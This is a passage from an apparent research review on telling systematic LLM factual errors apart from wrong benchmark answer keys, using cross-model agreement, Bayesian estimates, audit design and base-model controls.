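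No clinician reviewed the flagged medical questions. The study's only human reviewer, a veterinarian, checked 50 of the automatic grades given to free-text answers and noted that two answer keys looked wrong.

### What people found when they checked

Bradley (2024, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*) looked at more extreme agreement, using answers from 37 models published by the makers of MMLU-Pro. This general-knowledge test has more than 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions. If each model had picked a wrong option at random, about 23 per cent of them should have chosen the most popular wrong option on a given question. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between about 23 and 100 per cent.

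On seven questions, 36 or all 37 of the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. According to a public list of doubtful MMLU-Pro questions, six of the seven had either a wrong key or more than one right option. This is strong evidence that the key is at fault when nearly all models agree. But Bradley regarded these cases as exceptional, and they are only seven of the 160 questions that every model missed.

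In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They listed 140 questions with doubtful answer keys, mostly because the models disagreed with the keys. They inspected three of these questions, all from GPQA Diamond, by hand. They found independent evidence that the key to one was wrong. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

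This check provides less evidence about agreement than it seems to, because all seven models had agreed against the key on just two GPQA questions, and only one of those was among the three inspected. That question was the only one of the three with a wrong key. Wang and colleagues concluded that such agreement "warrants label review but is not evidence of a label error". This is slightly too strong, since agreement against a key is some evidence of an error whenever it happens more often with wrong keys than with right ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models share a mistake.

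### How often models share a mistake

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images with four options each. When two of the three models they compared were both wrong, the models chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 per cent of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that the two models' choices no longer belonged to the same question, the rate fell to 26 or 27 per cent.

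On 134 questions, all the models' readable answers gave the same option, which differed from the answer key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions "candidates" for human review rather than errors in the key, because models that share mistakes so often will sometimes all be wrong together. An earlier version of their software, which sometimes replaced a model's answer with the key, found only 12 such questions.

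A wrong key can itself produce this kind of match, because two models that both know the truth will both choose it and both be marked wrong. Suppose that a share $w$ of the joint errors come from wrong keys, that the models always match on those, and that they match on the rest at the shuffled rate $b$. The overall rate is then $r = w + (1-w)b$, so

$$w = \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

For MMStar this gives a $w$ between a half and two-thirds, so wrong keys would have to cause at least half of the joint errors to explain the result without any shared mistakes. That share is high but possible here. The 134 questions are 8.9 per cent of the benchmark, and Degtiarev and colleagues note that a separate study with fresh human labels found error rates of the same order.

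Ding's main experiment had shown that one model's confident errors often recur with other people's prompts. In a similar comparison between providers, Ding tested whether another company's models make the same errors. Three of Anthropic's Claude models each answered 48 GPQA questions ten times, and GPT-4.1 data existed for 46 of these questions. For the questions that both a Claude model and GPT-4.1 got wrong, Ding counted how often their most common answers were the same wrong option.

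With three wrong options, random choice would produce a match one time in three, but models also favour certain letters. Ding therefore kept each model's set of wrong letters and repeatedly reassigned them among the questions at random. This permutation test shows how often the models would match through their letter habits alone:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Match rate | Expected from letter habits | p |
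|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The match is clearly above chance for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus. The models were also mostly confident in their errors, and their self-consistency averaged at least 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for the Claude models. All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these six, every model answered D and the key was B.

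Ding notes that flawed questions could have caused some of these matches, but wrong keys alone are unlikely to explain them. By the formula above, about eight of the 46 questions (17 per cent) would need wrong keys to produce the match rates for Haiku and Sonnet. If 17 per cent of GPQA Diamond's 198 keys were wrong, the seven strong models that Wang and colleagues tested should have agreed against the key on many questions, but they did so on only two. The samples are small, and Ding describes the comparison as exploratory.

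Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on MMLU, a four-option test, and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average. Among 349 models on a test where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, but mistakes in the answer key would produce the same trend, because they account for a larger share of a better model's errors.

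*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of shared mistakes. Models that missed a question in its benchmark chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. So on at least 6 per cent of questions, the best model agreed with the key when the majority vote did not. Wrong keys could explain those cases only if the best model had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

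### The probability that the key is wrong

Let $e$ be the share of keys that are wrong, $a$ the probability that the models agree on the truth when the key is wrong, and $s$ the probability that they agree on one false answer when the key is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is wrong once the models have agreed against it is

$$P = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)s}$$

Take 10,000 questions with 3 per cent wrong keys, and suppose the models agree on the truth for 70 per cent of those. They will then agree against 210 wrong keys. If they share a mistake on only one in 10,000 of the other questions, they will agree against about one right key, and $P$ is about 99.5 per cent. If they share a mistake on 2 per cent of them, they will agree against 194 right keys, and $P$ falls to about 52 per cent. With $a$ still at 70 per cent, other values give:

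| Shared mistakes ($s$) | 1% of keys wrong | 3% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 26% | 52% | 80% |
| 5% | 12% | 30% | 61% |

It is easy to arrive at the lowest value of $s$ by assuming that models err independently. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula that shows how much this matters. If $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and $m$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer, then $M$ models all give that answer with probability

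$$m^M\,\text{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]$$

where the average E runs over the questions. Suppose that four models are each wrong on a fifth of the questions and choose the tempting answer half the time when they are wrong. If every question is equally hard, all four make the same mistake with probability $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. If they all fail on the same fifth of the questions, the probability is $0.2 \times 0.5^4$, or 1.25 per cent. The models are equally accurate in both cases, but shared mistakes are 125 times as common in the second.

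Liu also counted how often four models from different companies all gave the same answer and it differed from the key. This happened on 3 per cent of GPQA questions and 14.3 per cent of a sample from MMLU-Pro. These counts include cases where the key is wrong, so they estimate the whole denominator of the formula for $P$. If 3 per cent of keys are wrong and $a$ is 70 per cent, the numerator is 2.1 per cent, and $P$ is 70 per cent for GPQA and 15 per cent for MMLU-Pro.

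Both values of $P$ are probably too high for that panel. Its majority answer was right on only 37 per cent of GPQA questions and 46 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, so the four models can't often have agreed on the correct answer. The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 88 and 86 per cent on the same benchmarks. A stronger panel would agree on the correct answer more often and share fewer mistakes, so its agreement would be better evidence of a wrong key.

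Agreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which keys to check, but it can't prove that a key is wrong. Even at a 15 per cent error rate, keys that the models agree against are five times as likely to be wrong as keys picked at random, so a reviewer who starts with them will find more errors per hour. But if a benchmark's makers changed every such key without checking, they would replace far more right answers than wrong ones.

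Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, used models' results in this way to choose which questions in a bioengineering test experts should review. They gave the 40 multiple-choice questions with the highest and lowest model accuracy to experts from other research groups, who didn't know which ones had low model accuracy. The experts flagged 21 for revision or removal. That total covers both kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much more often the hard ones were faulty.

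Screening of this kind also misses errors. If the models have learned the same false answer that the key gives, they will match it, and if they haven't learned the correct answer, they may give different answers from one another. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested other warning signs, based on how models' probabilities for the options change when a question is altered. The best one caught four of nine MMLU questions that experts had labelled as flawed. Finding few suspicious questions is therefore weak evidence that a key is sound.

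### From multiple choice to open answers

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, but factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA ask for open-ended answers. Models rarely give the same open-ended answer by chance, so the same level of agreement should be stronger evidence against the answer key. Liu's results on competition mathematics fit this expectation, since the four models never all gave the same wrong number on any of 60 AIME problems.

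But models sometimes give the same wrong answer even to open questions. The same four models agreed on a wrong answer to 4 per cent of 674 olympiad problems, which is more than on GPQA, although some of those may be grading errors or wrong keys. Models also invent the same things when they write freely. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code written in the Rust programming language, 55 per cent of the non-existent modules models referred to appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25 per cent for other kinds of invention. It is easy to check whether a module exists, so a wrong key is an unlikely explanation.

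Models also share errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that nobody would know exactly, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the keys as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3 per cent, so wrong keys were not the main cause. But two estimates can both be too high without being the same, and this study doesn't show how often models give an identical false answer.

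*HalluScore* (2026) reports a 69.8 per cent overlap between the questions on which two Qwen models hallucinated, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35 per cent. These figures show that some questions are hard for many models, but the models may have given different wrong answers. Studies of factual questions often leave this possibility open.

Open questions also make it harder for models to agree on the truth. *From Small to Large* withheld the options from the questions in three of its benchmarks, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Several models will seldom all know an obscure fact, so $a$ could be far below 70 per cent on a set like PopQA. Suppose that 3 per cent of keys are wrong, the models agree on the truth for only 10 per cent of those, and they share a mistake on 0.5 per cent of the other questions. When the models agree on an answer that differs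 from the key, the probability that the key is wrong is then 38 per cent. This is lower than in the example with 2 per cent shared mistakes, even though shared mistakes are a quarter as common.

Ambiguous and narrow keys also affect agreement differently. If a question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, some models may name June Lockhart and others Molly Parker, so the ambiguity would produce disagreement. A key that accepts only "biodiversity" could instead produce agreement on an answer marked wrong, if every model prefers "species richness". A grader also has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, and any grading errors affect the agreement count.

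None of these experiments measured agreement against the answer keys of TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA or SimpleQA, so how much agreement means on those benchmarks is still unknown.

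## Testing both explanations together: a worked estimate

A confident error counts as systematic only if the model repeats it and an audit confirms the answer key. The repetition test should come first, because questions with wrong keys pass it more easily than real errors do, and only a later audit can remove them.

### The procedure

Researchers should set the confidence threshold on other questions, or choose it before they see any results. A threshold chosen to suit the answers under study will partly fit chance patterns in them. Valjakka and colleagues faced this problem when choosing cut-offs for their similarity scores. They treated the value that worked best on the whole data set as an optimistic upper bound. For their main estimate, they chose the cut-off on two thirds of the data and applied it to the remaining third, then repeated this for the other thirds.

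The next step is to ask each question again. The original answer put the error on the list, so it can't also count as evidence that the error recurs. It is reasonable to draw ten new samples under each of five wordings, at a temperature of 1 and with no top-p cut-off. The error passes if the original false answer makes up at least 30 of the 50 samples and is the most common answer under at least four wordings. An answer that the model gives three times in ten would reach 30 out of 50 about once in 100,000 tries, and one that it gives half the time would do so about once in ten.

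Researchers also have to check the paraphrases, because one that changes the question can make a stable error seem to disappear. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what models do after a user talks them into a false answer. They took questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a fourth set, and used only those that a model answered correctly in both the original wording and an independent paraphrase. Two of the researchers reviewed 690 items without seeing any model's results and accepted 462. The review also covered the paraphrases and the false alternatives, which other models had written, so the rejected third isn't a rate of answer-key errors. But it suggests that researchers should check automatic paraphrases before using them.

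The audit should sample from the errors that passed, not from the original list. Selecting questions that models got wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys, sometimes by a lot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used human labels to estimate a label error rate of 41 per cent among images selected because models had failed on them.

Reviewers also need controls that they can't tell apart from the suspect questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, reports an audit of all 73 questions with suspect reference answers and two random control groups of 40. One control group came from 305 questions on which the benchmark had never rejected a model's answer. Three of those 40 had defective reference answers, or 7.5 per cent, with an interval from 1.6 to 20.4 per cent. The reviewers saw no model answers, because showing rejected answers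 for the other questions would have revealed which ones belonged to this group.

An audit of confident errors also needs two kinds of planted control. The auditors can imitate an answer-key mistake by taking a question the model answered correctly and replacing the answer in the key with a plausible false one. They can imitate a real model error by pairing a verified key with a false answer from another model.

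The last step is to multiply the shares. If $r$ is the share of confident errors that pass the repetition test, and $q$ is the share of those survivors for which the key and the marking are sound, the share of supported systematic errors is

$$s = r\,q, \qquad \text{SE}(s) \approx \sqrt{q^2\,\text{SE}(r)^2 + r^2\,\text{SE}(q)^2}$$

where SE is the standard error.

### An invented set of 1,000 confident errors

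Suppose that a benchmark reports 1,000 confident errors, and that the truth, which the researchers don't know, is as follows:

| | Confident errors | Pass the repetition test |
|---|---|---|
| False answer, sound key | 900 | 544 |
| Correct answer, wrong key | 100 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 |

The researchers see only the bottom row, so $r$ is 0.64. They audit a random 200 of the 640 survivors and find a wrong key in 30, so $q$ is 0.85. The estimate is $0.64 \times 0.85 = 0.544$, or 544 supported systematic errors.

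The standard errors are 0.0152 for $r$ and 0.0252 for $q$, which gives 0.0207 for the product and a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 58 per cent. This calculation treats the 1,000 errors as a sample of those the model would make on other questions of the same kind. Drawing 500 answers to each question instead of 50 would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions were sampled. Wang calls this data noise, and only more questions can reduce it. If many questions share a template, as in PopQA, the correct interval is wider.

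Auditing a random sample of the original 1,000 errors would have overcounted the real errors that passed the repetition test by 32. About 10 per cent of the sample would have been wrong keys, giving an estimate of $0.64 \times 0.90 = 0.576$, or 576 real errors. The estimate is too high because wrong keys passed the test 96 per cent of the time and real errors only 60 per cent.

The estimate so far assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they caught 40 of 50 planted false keys and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 sound ones. They rejected 15 per cent of the keys they reviewed, but after correcting for their mistakes, an estimated 16.7 per cent were wrong. The share of supported errors then falls to 53 per cent, and uncertainty about the reviewers' accuracy widens the interval to 48–59 per cent.

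Some of the 360 errors that failed the repetition test aren't flukes, because the model gives those answers about half the time, or only under certain wordings. The estimate therefore counts only the errors that met the stated rule for being systematic, and a looser rule would count more.

### Studies that have applied both checks

The physics re-grading by Ansari and colleagues comes closest to this procedure on a frontier model. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with tools on the fifth, and stopped as soon as the grader accepted an answer. It failed every attempt at 98 questions. The expert review attributed only 8 of those failures to the model, so failing every attempt usually indicated a bad question.

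The 8 per cent figure is uncertain. Two reviewers labelled 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each case, but even if all 13 had gone against the model, it would have made at most 21 errors, or 21 per cent. The reviewers could also see the key, the model's response and a preliminary AI review, and they saw no accepted answers as controls. The audit kept only one response per question, so it doesn't show whether the model repeated the same wrong answer or gave different ones.

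Answering questions about medical guidelines is closer to factual recall. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 160 items that an automatic verifier had flagged in four set-ups' answers about heart disease. Of the 50 items flagged in only one set-up, 13 (26 per cent) were real hallucinations, compared with 31 of the 55 (56 per cent) flagged in all four. Items flagged in all four were therefore about twice as likely to be real errors, but 24 of them were still false alarms. In 18 of these, the verifier had misjudged the answer in every set-up. The other six came from differences between sources or versions of the guidelines.

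Frontier models can repeat their errors consistently. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study using the American law school admission test, reports that frontier models gave the same answer all five times to 89 to 95 per cent of 1,037 questions. Their wrong answers usually recurred all five times, and taking a majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Chance explains such errors poorly, but repeating a question doesn't check its answer key, and these multiple-choice questions test reasoning rather than factual recall.

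No published study appears to have checked a frontier model's confident errors of factual recall for both answer-key mistakes and chance. For smaller models, we can indirectly set an upper limit on how many of these errors wrong answer keys could explain.

### A base model as a control for wrong keys

Huang and colleagues tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on the same questions, scored with the same answer keys. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave 1,406 confident answers that matched the key and 38 that didn't. The assumption most favourable to the key-error explanation is that the model was right all 38 times and the key was wrong. The rate of wrong keys among its confident answers would then be $38/1{,}444$, or 2.6 per cent. Any real mistake by the model among the 38 would lower this rate.

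The tuned version had 4,996 confident answers marked right and 596 marked wrong. If wrong keys reject its correct answers at the same rate, there are at most 38 rejections for every 1,406 acceptances. With $R$ for confident answers marked right and $W$ for those marked wrong, the number that wrong keys can explain is at most

$$K_{\text{tuned}} = R_{\text{tuned}} \times \frac{W_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{base}}} = 4{,}996 \times \frac{38}{1{,}406} \approx 135$$

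The same calculation works for all five pairs:

| Model | Base, right / wrong | Highest rate of wrong keys | Tuned, right / wrong | Most that wrong keys explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,406 / 38 | 2.6% | 4,996 / 596 | 135 (23%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2,378 / 97 | 3.9% | 4,133 / 1,366 | 169 (12%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,885 / 50 | 2.6% | 5,140 / 1,768 | 136 (8%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,690 / 56 | 3.2% | 4,766 / 560 | 158 (28%) |
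| Qwen3-14B | 2,727 / 104 | 3.7% | 6,727 / 2,061 | 257 (12%) |

For comparison, a flat rate of 3 per cent, like OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, would explain about 128 of the tuned Mistral-7B's 1,366 errors.

If these rates hold, wrong keys can't account for most of the increase after tuning. Llama's error count rose by 558, from 38 to 596. Wrong keys might explain 135 of the tuned model's errors, but 38 of those were already in the base model's count, so wrong keys could explain 97 of the added errors, or 17 per cent. Across the five pairs, this share runs from 5 to 20 per cent. However, the base count is small enough that chance could have changed it noticeably. A 95 per cent interval for a count of 38 runs from about 27 to 52, and at the upper end wrong keys could explain about 185 of the tuned model's 596 errors.

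Yet wrong keys could account for most or all of the base model's confident errors, and this makes the reported ratios unstable. The table shows what happens to the Llama comparison after subtracting the errors that wrong keys would cause at different rates:

| Wrong keys | Real errors, base | Real errors, tuned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 596 | 16 | 558 |
| 1% | 24 | 546 | 23 | 522 |
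| 2% | 9 | 494 | 53 | 485 |

As the rate approaches 2.6 per cent, the base model's real errors approach zero and the ratio grows without limit, but the difference falls only to 461. It is therefore much safer to say that tuning added roughly 460 to 560 confident errors than that it multiplied them by 16.

The ceilings also allow a rough combined test on published numbers. On the more plausible reading of Huang and colleagues' resampling results, 44.1 per cent of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors came back in all ten samples at a temperature of 1, as did 49.5 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. Wrong keys explain at most 12 and 8 per cent of these models' confident errors. In the worst case, all the errors explained by wrong keys came back in all ten samples, so their share should be subtracted rather than multiplied. That leaves at least 32 per cent of Mistral's confident errors and 42 per cent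 of Qwen's as both repeatable and false. These figures don't test whether the errors survive rewording of the questions, and they hold only if the base model is a fair control.

### Where the control could fail

The base and tuned versions of a model are confident about different questions. The tuned Llama gave 5,592 confident answers and the base model gave 1,444, so the base model gave no confident answer to at least 4,148 of the tuned model's questions, and its answers to those can't help us check the key. Wrong keys could explain all 596 of the tuned model's confident errors if the key was wrong for 10.7 per cent of its confident answers and the model was never wrong when confident. That is unlikely but not absurd, given that Haas and colleagues removed 12 per cent of a hard set of questions because of conflicting sources. The rate would have to be similar for Mistral-Nemo, and 23 to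 26 per cent for Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models, which is much harder to believe.

Answer keys may also be less accurate for obscure facts, where tuned models make most of their confident errors. Comparing the question sets partly tests this. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the base Llama had 3,510 confident answers marked right and 15 marked wrong, which puts the ceiling on the key error rate at 0.4 per cent. On TriviaQA it had 3,180 and 8, for a ceiling of 0.3 per cent. So the keys don't look much worse on PopQA, at least where the base model was confident. But it was probably confident about the better-known subjects, and the tuned model's extra confident answers may be about the others. Restricting the comparison to questions on which both versions are confident would remove this problem, but would leave most of the tuned model's errors untested.

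The ceiling may not hold if the base model has memorised benchmark answers. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, so a base model could have learned a wrong answer key from the web. It would then be marked correct for giving that wrong answer, and the question wouldn't be among its 38 errors. If tuning moves the model to the true answer, the same key produces an apparent error that can't be predicted from the control.

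Researchers can look for traces of this kind of memorisation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that one leading reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with probable labelling mistakes 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which is about labelling the meaning a word has in a sentence, describes a direct test. If a model is repeating the public labels, its accuracy should fall on items whose labels researchers have corrected, because it will keep giving the old answer. The audit of confident errors would supply the corrected keys this test needs.

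The remaining weakness is that the counts differ between tables. Huang and colleagues report 1,406 confident right answers for the base Llama in their main results, but 6,690 in the breakdown by question set, with 23 wrong. In their results for the stages of Tülu 3 training, the same base model has about 1,445 right and 63 wrong. The highest possible rate of wrong keys is therefore 2.6, 0.3 or 4.2 per cent, depending on the table. Applied to the tuned model's 4,996 right answers, these rates explain at most 135, 17 or 218 of its 596 confident errors. Wrong keys therefore leave at least 378 errors unexplained.
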